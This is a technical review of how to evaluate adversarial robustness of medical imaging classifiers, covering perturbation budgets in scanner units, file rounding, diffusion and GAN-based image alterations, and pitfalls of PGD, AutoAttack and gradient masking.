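CT scanners measure in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. A scan holds more levels than a screen can usefully show, so software applies a display window, which maps a chosen range of HU onto the range from black to white and clips everything outside it. According to *View it like a radiologist* (2023), developers usually treat CT images like ordinary pictures after this step. If ε is a fraction of the range from black to white, its size in HU is ε times the width of the window.

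| What the 0-to-1 range covers | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, window of 400 HU | 1.6 HU | 6.3 HU | 12.5 HU |
| CT, window of 1,500 HU | 5.9 HU | 23.5 HU | 47.1 HU |
| 8-bit file | 1 level | 4 levels | 8 levels |
| 12-bit file, full range | 16 levels | 64 levels | 128 levels |
| 16-bit file, full range | 257 levels | 1,028 levels | 2,056 levels |

CT window settings vary widely in practice. *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT* (2025) notes wide variation even among studies that all outline liver tumours. Two papers that both report "4/255 on CT" may therefore have allowed changes that differ almost fourfold in size.

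The larger of those changes can equal the contrast of the object the model is meant to detect. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a network that searches a plastic test object for cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide with a contrast of 45 or 55 HU. An attacker can darken the pixels inside a cylinder by ε and brighten those around it by ε, which changes the contrast by 2ε. With a window of 1,500 HU, a budget of 4/255 is 23.5 HU, so the attacker could change the contrast by 47 HU, enough to erase a 45 HU cylinder. With a window of 400 HU, the same budget would remove only 12.5 of the 45 HU.

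The change to an image that a given ε allows also depends on how the network's input is scaled. Many pipelines scale pixels to between −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, which halves the change. Others subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, often about 0.225, so a change of 0.01 at the network's input is only a little over half a grey level. MRI values have no fixed unit. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026), which concerns image reconstruction software, uses a budget of 0.000001. On a 0-to-1 scale, that would be about 1/4,000 of a grey level. Such a small budget presumably works because the raw measurements are also tiny.

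With a fixed per-pixel bound, the L2 size of the allowed change also grows with image size. L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it equals ε√n if each of n pixels moves by ε. For a single-channel image, a per-pixel bound of 4/255 therefore allows an L2 change of 3.5 at 224 × 224 pixels and 16 at 1,024 × 1,024. Keeping the L2 size at 3.5 on the larger image would limit the change to less than one grey level per pixel. Many networks were built for colour photographs and receive a greyscale scan copied into three channels. Changing each channel separately allows √3 times as much L2 change and produces a faintly coloured radiograph that no X-ray machine could have made. The remedy is to compute one change and copy it into all three channels.

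At the same ε and scale, a change can be easier to see in some images than in others. Bortsova and colleagues compared altered images with their originals at budgets from 0.01 to 0.06 on the −1-to-1 scale. At 0.02, they could see a subtle change on chest X-rays but almost none on retinal photographs and microscope images. The first authors made these judgements themselves on a subset of the images, so this is a rough guide. The budget also affected the result, with transferred PGD lowering the chest X-ray AUROC to 0.65 at 0.01 and to 0.45 at 0.06.

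Testing a range of ε values avoids depending on one arbitrary choice, but the range has to start below the point where the models break. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, the white-box success rate against convolutional networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% as ε rose from 2/255 to 32/255. The paper takes this as evidence that budget and success are decoupled. A simpler explanation is that the smallest budget was already large enough to break the models.

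### From the computed image to the stored file

Attack code works with decimal numbers, while most image files store whole numbers. If a pixel has the value 100 in an 8-bit file and the attack raises it to 100.3, saving the file rounds it back to 100. Any change smaller than half a storage step disappears. In a 12-bit file covering the same range, the same change would be almost five levels, and most of it would survive.

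A careful attacker can work around rounding. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, describes changes so small that rounding can make the attack fail. When this happens, the paper adjusts the rounded image one pixel at a time by whole levels until the attack works again. This repair never failed, and the paper counts an attack as successful only after this step. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, instead use the gradient to decide whether to round each pixel up or down. They report that this preserves attacks better than ordinary rounding across ten models and fourteen attack methods. Rounding a pixel away from its original value can push it over its budget, so the evaluator has to check the limit again afterwards.

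Saving an image as a JPEG rounds pixel values to whole levels and also discards fine detail. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often undid small FGSM changes, but not larger ones.

Shrinking the image can hurt or help the attacker. Suppose the software reduces a radiograph from 2,048 to 256 pixels a side by averaging blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. Random changes to the pixels in a block mostly cancel, so their typical effect on the average is an eighth of their original size, but if all 64 pixels change by the same amount, the average changes by that amount too. The attacker can also make smaller changes to the average. Raising 19 of the 64 pixels by one level raises it by about 0.3 levels. A change too small to store in the shrunken image can therefore reach the model through the larger file, provided the software does not round the averages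 to whole levels.

For these reasons the attack should run through the real preprocessing. If T stands for the windowing and shrinking, the search becomes:

maximise L(θ, T(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the full-size file, and x + δ may contain only values that the file can store. Gradients can flow back through averaging and through a linear window, but not through clipping, because changing a pixel far outside the window has no effect on the model. After the search, the evaluator saves the image in the format the hospital uses, reloads it, runs the unmodified software and counts only the errors that remain.

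The public NIH chest X-rays and the JPEG version of MIMIC-CXR come as 8-bit files. To match them, *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) had to convert 16-bit radiographs from a third collection by stretching the window set by the hospital over the range from 0 to 255. One grey level in a converted image is 1/255 of that window, not of the range the original file could hold.

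### Do medical classifiers fail at smaller budgets?

Ma and colleagues concluded that attacks on medical images need less perturbation than attacks on photographs. They trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on three two-class tasks and raised ε from 0.2/255 to 5/255. The table shows white-box accuracy at 1/255.

| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
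| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Even with a perturbation budget of 0.3/255, PGD cut chest X-ray accuracy to 0.56%. The pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the stated budgets may be half as large in grey levels as they appear. Rounding to 8 bits would then undo a 0.3/255 change to any pixel that started as a whole grey level.

For photographs, they cite budgets above 8/255, a figure they did not measure themselves but took from a 2017 paper by Kurakin and colleagues. It refers to targeted attacks, whereas the medical attacks were untargeted. Making a model label a cat specifically as a teapot, among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, is much harder than causing any error in a two-class model.

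They do have some direct evidence. When they plotted the loss around example images, it rose steeply near the medical images and stayed fairly flat near the photographs. They attribute this mainly to applying a network designed for a large, varied task to a simple task.

The number of classes probably doesn't explain the gap, at least for white-box attacks. On chest X-rays, accuracy under PGD at 0.3/255 fell from 0.56% with two classes to 0.08% with four, although the four-class model was also less accurate to begin with. If that trend continued to 1,000 classes, photographs would be easier to attack than medical images. By contrast, Dong and colleagues found that transferred attacks were much less effective against multi-class medical models than against binary ones. They suggest this is because more complex decision boundaries differ more between architectures.

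Resolution cannot explain a difference from ImageNet either, because those images were the same size. It could explain much of the difference from CIFAR-10, the other photograph collection that Ma and colleagues mention, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels. At that size, a per-pixel budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of 1.0 per channel. At 224 × 224, a budget of only 1.14/255 allows the same L2 change, and this is close to the budget at which the medical models failed.

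The choice of network can greatly affect robustness. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, trained five networks on the children's pneumonia X-rays, which all reached 96% to 97% accuracy on unaltered images. Under PGD with ε = 1 (apparently 1/255), accuracy fell to 0.8% for ResNet-50, 15% for an eight-layer ResNet, and 88% for a plain five-layer network. On retinal OCT scans at twice that budget, accuracy was 36% for ResNet-50 and 78% for the five-layer network. The five-layer network is simpler in that it has fewer layers, but its wide filters still give it about 8.5 million weights. A stronger attack might close some of the gap. But if most of the gap is real, the fragility that Ma and colleagues measured is largely due to the network they chose, which fits their own explanation better than it fits a general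 claim about medical images.

Their chest X-ray classifier also performed poorly. Its accuracy was 94% but its AUROC was only 0.61, which suggests that it predicted "no finding" for most patients, whether or not they were ill.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, repeats the claim that medical systems are less stable than photograph classifiers. It cites accuracies of 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI at ε = 0.004, or about one grey level. These figures and the results above are good evidence that undefended medical classifiers often fail at around one grey level. It remains unproven that medical images are inherently easier to attack. A fair test would compare medical and photograph classifiers that have the same architecture, number of classes and image size, and similar accuracy before the attack, using the same untargeted attack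 on both.

### Changes that a pixel limit does not describe

A per-pixel limit rules out many changes that a doctor would consider harmless. Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, altered only one or a few pixels, but by any amount. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 842 billion possible one-pixel changes, so they used an evolutionary search that keeps 100 candidates and repeatedly recombines them. They report that most of the medical images could be made adversarial. Turning one black pixel white is the largest change possible under a per-pixel measure, but its L2 size is 1, less than a third of what a per-pixel limit of 4/255 allows across a 224 × 224 image. The visible patches that Finlayson and colleagues tested also exceed any small per-pixel limit, while leaving most of the scan untouched.

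A bias field is a gradual change in brightness across an image. *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* (2024), a survey, mentions an attack that computes such a field to deceive a model. Brightening one side of a radiograph by 10% changes a pixel of value 200 by 20 levels, far more than the 8 levels that a budget of 8/255 allows, but a radiologist might take it for uneven exposure. The change also remains when the image is downsized, because neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts.

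Conversely, a small budget can allow a change that matters to the doctor. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (2024) describes small, bounded changes to the scanner's measurements that alter how a lung nodule looks in the reconstructed image. The attack is designed to change how malignant the nodule appears, so the doctor no longer sees the same evidence.

### A text-guided attack on chest X-rays

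Pal and colleagues dropped the pixel limit and used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to make the changes. They kept the model's weights frozen. The attack works on one radiograph at a time.

1. An encoder compresses the radiograph into a smaller array of numbers, z₀.
2. The attack mixes in random noise n, giving zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · n, where αₜ sets how much of the original remains.
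3. The generator estimates the noise, guided by the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", in which t is an invented word with no fixed meaning. The attack removes the estimated noise, and a decoder turns the result back into a radiograph.
4. The target classifier scores the new radiograph. Gradients flow back through the generator to the text encoder, which adjusts the prompt's meaning so that the next radiograph is more likely to be misclassified.

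This white-box attack keeps the successful image with the smallest squared pixel difference from the original. The table gives AUROC for a classifier that detects only atelectasis and for one that covers 15 diseases.

| Task | Attack | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | None | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Atelectasis | FGSM | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Atelectasis | PGD | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
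| Atelectasis | Carlini–Wagner | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Atelectasis | Diffusion | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 15 diseases | None | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 15 diseases | FGSM | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 15 diseases | PGD | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 diseases | Carlini–Wagner | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 15 diseases | Diffusion | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

They also used SSIM, LPIPS and FID to measure how closely the altered images resembled the originals. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares features extracted by a neural network, and FID compares the statistics of two whole sets of images. For both LPIPS and FID, lower scores indicate greater similarity.

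| Attack | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.52 | 0.81 | 146 |
| PGD | 0.81 | 0.61 | 86 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.85 | 0.24 | 63 |
| Diffusion | 0.91 | 0.17 | 51 |

On these figures, the diffusion attack did the most damage while staying closest to the originals. But the ranking compares an attack without a fixed pixel budget with attacks that normally have one, and Pal and colleagues do not state ε for FGSM or PGD. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* cites an SSIM above 0.985 as the level at which people no longer notice a change, and reports that attacks on photographs at 2/255 meet it. The FGSM images fall below that level, so their budget must have been large. The diffusion images, at 0.91, fall below it too. The pixel attacks may also have been badly run, since white-box PGD lowered ResNet's AUROC for atelectasis only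 from 0.76 to 0.75.

The comparison also lacks a control. Encoding a radiograph, adding noise and decoding it changes the image even with an ordinary prompt, and this alone might lower a classifier's AUROC. Without results for images reconstructed with an ordinary prompt, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the search for a harmful prompt.

Simple defences barely helped. For the 15-disease EfficientNet, JPEG compression raised AUROC under the diffusion attack from 0.44 to 0.46, and retraining with 75% adversarial samples raised it to 0.54.

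The most valuable part of the study is a clinician's reading of the generated images. The diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images and 73.8% of the multi-disease images. By the clinician's reading, the images whose diagnosis changed are not adversarial examples, and a classifier that changed its answer on them may have been right to do so. These make up more than a quarter of the multi-disease images, and the AUROC calculation still uses their original labels, which probably exaggerates the attack's effect.

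Pal and colleagues acknowledge the limitation of using only one clinician, but they do not state how many images the clinician read. Doctors sometimes read the same radiograph differently the second time. The study had no second reading of unaltered images to measure how often this happens, so it is unknown how much of the 26.2% the generator caused.

### Altered mammograms and five readers

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, deliberately altered the evidence of cancer in mammograms. They used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. They trained one generator to insert cancerous tissue into negative images and another to remove it from positive ones. They trained each generator against a second network that classified images as real or generated.

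The classifier had an AUROC of 0.82 on the real test images. At the standard threshold, it correctly classified 44 of 74 positive images and 319 of 364 negative ones. Altering these 363 correctly classified images with the generators changed the classification of 251 (69.1%). Removing cancer changed it for 42 of the 44 positive images (95.5%), and inserting cancer changed it for 209 of the 319 negative ones (65.5%).

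When Zhou and colleagues gave the fake images the opposite label from their originals, the classifier's AUROC was 0.94, higher than on real images. The classifier was mostly right about the images it received, in which cancer had been artificially added or removed, even though its answers were wrong about the patients.

Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them fake, was real. Afterwards they studied 100 real images side by side with their fake versions, and judged 440 new images. The table shows their results before and after this training.

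| Reader's experience | Fakes spotted | Real images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

The two columns have to be read together. The least experienced reader initially spotted 44% of the fakes but also failed to recognise 39% of the real images as real, which is little better than guessing. The reader with 13 years' experience spotted more fakes after training, largely because they doubted more images of both kinds. Only the reader with 12 years' experience clearly improved, from 67% to 75% of all images classified correctly.

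The readers saw the images at reduced resolution, which may have hidden some flaws. More importantly, they did not make a diagnosis. A reader can call an image real and still see the inserted tumour, or notice that it is fake and still know what the patient has. The results measure how well specialists detect tampering, but cannot show whether they would still reach the same diagnosis after it.

### Showing that the correct diagnosis has survived

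Balli and colleagues require that h(x) = h(x′), where x is the original image, x′ is the perturbed image, and h is what a human observer would report from each. An evaluator has to show this separately from the attack's effect on the model.

Similarity scores cannot show whether a change to an image is clinically acceptable, because they average over the whole image. For peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a common score, *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* cites 40 decibels as the level above which a change is invisible. On a 224 × 224 image, changing every pixel value by 4/255 gives a PSNR of 36 decibels, so this faint noise counts as visible. Erasing a nodule 10 pixels square and 0.1 brighter than its surroundings counts as invisible, because the PSNR is 47 decibels.

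The direct evidence is a reader study in which doctors diagnose the altered images. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* is a good model, although it tested blurring rather than attacks. Ten radiologists read 720 mammography exams and decided whether each breast was malignant. Each exam had a different amount of blur for each radiologist, so nobody had to judge the same exam twice. An attack study could distribute original and altered scans among its readers in the same way, without telling them which are which. It could also give each reader some unaltered scans twice to measure how much their diagnoses vary when the image stays the same.

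If the readers' diagnosis changes in none of 100 altered images, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 images. Rare findings need enough cases to be assessed separately. Only 62 of the 1,440 breasts in the mammography exams had cancer, so an average over all of them would mostly reflect breasts without cancer. An attack should count as successful only if the classifier's answer changed and the readers' diagnosis did not.

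Evaluators who cannot afford radiologists can first check a small per-pixel budget by converting 2ε into the scan's own units and comparing it with the contrast of the faintest finding the model is supposed to detect. If 2ε is at least as large as that contrast, an attacker can erase the finding within the budget, and evaluators can no longer assume the original label is correct.

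## Attack strength: how a weak attack makes a model look robust

An attack searches within the chosen perturbation budget for altered images that the model misclassifies, and it can miss some. The measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the true one, and an evaluator who runs several attacks should count an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images correctly, one attack succeeds on images 1 to 300, and another succeeds on images 201 to 480. The measured robust accuracy is 70% with the first attack alone, 72% with the second alone, and 52% with both.

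A weak attack can greatly overstate robustness, even in work by specialists. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack and ran it on 49 defended models from recent papers, all trained on photographs or handwritten digits. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for 48 of the models, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. Some of the original papers had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences.

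### What can go wrong inside PGD

An evaluator who runs PGD must choose the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts, the loss, and rules for when to stop and which image to keep. A bad choice of any one can make the attack fail.

An attack can move a pixel no further than the number of steps times the step size. The three-pixel model from earlier has a logit of 0.20, which falls by 0.09 for every 0.01 that the pixels move in the worst direction. Ten steps of 0.001 move each pixel by at most 0.01, which lowers the logit only to 0.11, so the model still predicts the finding. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.5 makes no difference, because the attack can't reach either limit. The model appears robust at every ε, although moving each pixel by about 0.022 is enough to change the prediction.

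Steps can also be too large. With a step of 2ε, a pixel jumps from one end of its allowed range to the other whenever its gradient changes sign, and the attack never converges. Adding more steps doesn't fix a bad step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven different step sizes on adversarially trained models, and the loss usually levelled off after a few steps. Very small steps delayed the plateau without giving a better result. A large number of steps is therefore weak evidence that an attack was strong.

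Their remedy, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size during the attack. The step size starts at 2ε, and momentum makes each move partly continue the previous one. In a 100-step run, APGD checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss found has not increased since. After each halving, it resumes from the image with the highest loss so far.

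Restarts matter because a search can get stuck. If a single run from a random starting point has a 20% chance of breaking a particular image, ten independent runs have an 89% chance. One defence in Croce and Hein's collection was tested unusually thoroughly by its developers, who ran PGD for 200 steps from each of 180 starting points and measured a robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack got 52.84% with far less computation. This was the only model for which AutoAttack did not lower the published figure.

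The choice of loss may deserve more attention than the choice of step size. Most studies maximise cross-entropy, the loss used in training. An alternative is the logit margin, the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Croce and Hein compared the two on 43 models. The best ordinary version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin. Keeping cross-entropy and switching to APGD's automatic step sizes lowered average accuracy by less than one point. On a few models, attacks using cross-entropy failed almost completely.

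The loss can fall between attack steps, so the last image is not always the most harmful. An implementation should check the image at every step and keep the most harmful one. Stopping at the first misclassification saves time and doesn't change robust accuracy, but it produces images that have only just crossed the decision boundary. Rounding these images to whole grey levels, or passing them to a slightly different model, can easily undo the attack.

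### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead the attack, making the model look robust when it isn't. Extreme confidence in the model's predictions is enough to cause it.

The three-pixel model has the logit z = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 2x₃ − 1, which is 0.2 for the image (0.60, 0.40, 0.50). Multiplying the three weights and the constant by 10 raises the logit to 2, and multiplying them by 100 raises it to 20. This scaling never changes the logit's sign, so at a probability threshold of 0.5 all three versions classify every image the same way and are equally robust. If the finding is present, the cross-entropy loss is −log σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function, and its gradient with respect to the logit is σ(z) − 1.

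| Weights multiplied by | Logit | Score | Exact gradient | Gradient in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.88 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.999999998 | −0.000000002 | 0 |

PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one unless rounding turns it into zero. Computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits, and the largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 0.99999994. The score at a logit of 20 is closer to 1 than to that number, so it is rounded to 1. Code that computes the gradient as σ(z) − 1 then gets exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so no pixel moves and the attack fails. This failure begins at a logit of about 17. Code that computes the same quantity as −1/(1 + eᶻ) keeps the tiny value and the correct signs, so the result of a robustness test can depend on which formula the software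 library uses.

Attacking the logit directly avoids the problem. The attacker maximises −z when the finding is present and z when it is absent. For the most confident version of the model, the gradient of −z with respect to the pixels is (−300, 400, −200), however high the score. One step of 0.05 gives the image (0.55, 0.45, 0.45), where the logit is −25, so the model that looked immune is now almost certain that the finding is absent.

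Croce and Hein found the same effect in a published defence that classified 81.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. Nearly all of its gradient entries were zero under cross-entropy loss. APGD reduced its accuracy to 79.7% with that loss and to 41.2% with a loss based on differences between logits. Croce and Hein also showed that dividing the model's logits by a constant, which changes none of its predictions, made ordinary PGD much more effective.

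*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (Yu, 2023) reports that when rounding errors are the main reason a model looks robust, losses that ignore some of the logits produce weaker attacks. This is a concern for models with many classes, but not for binary classifiers, whose margin uses every logit.

Gradient masking has other causes too. A rounding step in preprocessing has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and a random step gives a different gradient each time. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews later work showing that even TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings.

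### AutoAttack, part by part

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, which removes the work of tuning them for each model and the risk of tuning them badly. The last column of the table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between each attack and the best of the four in Croce and Hein's tests.

| Part | How it searches | Effort per image | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient of the usual loss | 100 steps | 89 points |
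| APGD with targeted DLR | Pushes the image towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes | 100 steps per class | Under 12 points |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary into each of nine wrong classes | 100 steps per class | 59 points |
| Square | Tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, using only the model's scores | 5,000 queries | 70 points |

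An image that survives has withstood up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. Many medical studies use 20 steps of PGD or fewer.

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the logit margin by another difference between logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the loss unchanged. Targeting each wrong class separately also strengthened the attack, lowering one defence's accuracy from 48.4% under the untargeted DLR attack to 35.9%.

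Evaluators run four attacks because the attacks fail on different models. The table shows robust accuracy for five defences on small photographs at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Original paper | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
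| A | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| B | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| C | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| D | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the adversarially trained model, the three gradient attacks gave results within half a point of each other, and the original figure was only three points too high. On defence B, an evaluator who used only APGD with cross-entropy would have reported 89.5% for a model with no robustness. On defence D, FAB broke no images, and Square was more effective than every gradient attack.

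Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) illustrates the difference with models that mask their gradients even though every component is differentiable. Square and similar attacks could partly break the individual models, but randomised ensembles of these models easily withstood such attacks and reached an estimated AutoAttack accuracy close to that of the best known defences. Talluri also cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The attack deals with cases where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and pulls the search in a poor direction.

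### Yes-or-no and multi-label models

AutoAttack was built for models that choose one answer from many, and its most reliable part does not work on most chest X-ray classifiers. If z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the logits in descending order, y is the correct class and t is the target class, the two losses are:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

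The first loss needs at least three classes, and the second, which AutoAttack's standard version uses, needs at least four. On a two-class model, the code looks up a third-highest logit that does not exist, and early versions crashed with an indexing error. Replacing z₍₃₎ with z₍₂₎ would not help, because with two classes the numerator and denominator would then be the same size. The loss would be −1 for every correctly classified image, which leaves no gradient.

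Dropping the DLR attack and running the other three leaves cross-entropy as the only loss that APGD maximises, and APGD with cross-entropy had the worst single failure in Croce and Hein's tests. A better option is to replace DLR with its numerator, the plain logit margin, as *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) does. The margin lacks DLR's protection against rescaling, but it worked as expected in the paper's experiments on two-class models.

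| Output of the model | What to change in AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Ten or more classes, one answer | Nothing |
| Four to nine classes, one answer | Lower the number of target classes |
| Three classes, one answer | Also replace targeted DLR with untargeted DLR |
| Two classes, or one sigmoid score | Replace DLR with the logit margin |
| Several sigmoid scores (multi-label) | Replace the losses and the definition of success |

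A model with a single sigmoid score first needs a second logit, because AutoAttack takes the class with the highest logit as the prediction. The evaluator can use the pair (0, z − τ), where z is the model's logit, τ = log(t / (1 − t)) and t is the decision threshold. For the nodule in the earlier example, with a logit of −2 and a threshold of 0.10, τ is −2.2 and the pair is (0, 0.2). The second logit is higher, so the prediction is "present", as it is under the 0.10 threshold. Leaving out τ would test the model at a threshold of 0.5 instead of the intended 0.10.

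Multi-label models take more work to evaluate, because the highest score alone doesn't determine their prediction. Suppose a radiograph shows both fluid and atelectasis, and the model gives them logits of 2 and 1. If an attack raises atelectasis to 2.1, it now has the highest score, so AutoAttack records a success even though the model still reports both findings correctly. If an attack instead lowers atelectasis to −1, the model misses a real finding, but AutoAttack records a failure because fluid still has the highest score.

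The evaluator can instead give each finding k its own margin, mₖ = zₖ − τₖ if the finding is present and τₖ − zₖ if it is absent. A negative margin means a wrong answer. To test whether an attacker can cause any error, the evaluator should attack each finding's margin in a separate run and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. To test whether an attacker can hide every disease, the attack should lower the largest margin among the findings that are present, because it succeeds only when all of those margins are negative. APGD and Square can both use these losses, which avoid the weakness of the summed loss described earlier.

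A paper that reports "AutoAttack" results on a two-class pneumonia model or a 14-disease chest X-ray model must have modified the standard version of the attack. Unless the paper describes the changes, readers cannot tell whether the strongest part of the test was run.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

Several quick tests can prove that an attack is weak, although nobody can prove that an attack is strong. The guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), made many of these tests standard. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) explains what failing some of them suggests.

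| What should happen | Why | Likely fault if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| An unlimited budget brings accuracy to zero | The attacker can swap in any other image | Masked gradients or broken code |
| A larger budget never raises accuracy | It includes every change the smaller one allowed | Step size, or masked gradients |
| A white-box attack does at least as well as a transfer attack | It has strictly more information | Masked gradients |
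| Many steps do at least as well as one | The first step is already available | Badly set step size, or masked gradients |
| A gradient-free attack does not win | Gradients should guide the search | Masked gradients |
| Random sampling finds nothing the attack missed | Random changes are a very poor search | Almost any fault |
| The attack breaks a similar undefended model | Undefended models are easy to break | Faulty code or settings |

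The first check is to run the attack with an unlimited perturbation budget, which tests whether the attack itself works. A working attack must reduce accuracy to zero, provided the model gives each answer to at least some images. With no limit on the changes, the attacker can turn a radiograph with pneumonia into a normal one. The answer "normal" is then correct for the altered image, but it counts as an error because the evaluation still uses the original label.

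A similar check works at ε = 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is half the full range. An attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle. The model assigns that grey image to one class, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of test images in the largest class. For the children's pneumonia test set described earlier, the limit is 62.5%. Any higher robust accuracy at this ε means the attack failed.

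Mahmood and colleagues give the clearest example of these checks failing. They trained six kinds of model to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper, using small greyscale images (40 by 50 pixels). One training set contained about 43,000 clear examples of filled and empty bubbles, and another added about 424,000 artificial borderline marks. They gave the models no defences and attacked each one on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles that it had classified correctly, using APGD with either cross-entropy or the logit margin as the loss. The table shows robust accuracy for some of the networks.

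| Network and training set | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, borderline marks added | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, borderline marks added | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, borderline marks added | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
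| VGG-16, borderline marks added | Margin | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the image with any other, yet the cross-entropy attack did not change any of the first ResNet-20's predictions. On the second, accuracy rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grew, which is impossible for a working attack. The check on the number of steps also failed. With the full budget and cross-entropy, single-step FGSM reduced the first ResNet-20's accuracy to 0%, while PGD, APGD and another many-step attack left it at 100%. Running only the three many-step attacks would have wrongly suggested that the model was robust, but adding FGSM would have exposed the failure.

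Mahmood and colleagues traced the failure to saturation. On the first step of PGD against the ResNet-20 trained on clear marks, the gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles. They also worked through two similar-looking borderline marks by hand. One had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and the softmax score of the wrong class came out as zero. The other had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, and the wrong class scored about 10⁻¹⁶, just enough to leave a usable gradient. A two-output softmax thus keeps a usable gradient at higher logits than the single sigmoid in the example above, but its gradient also vanishes when the logits are large enough.

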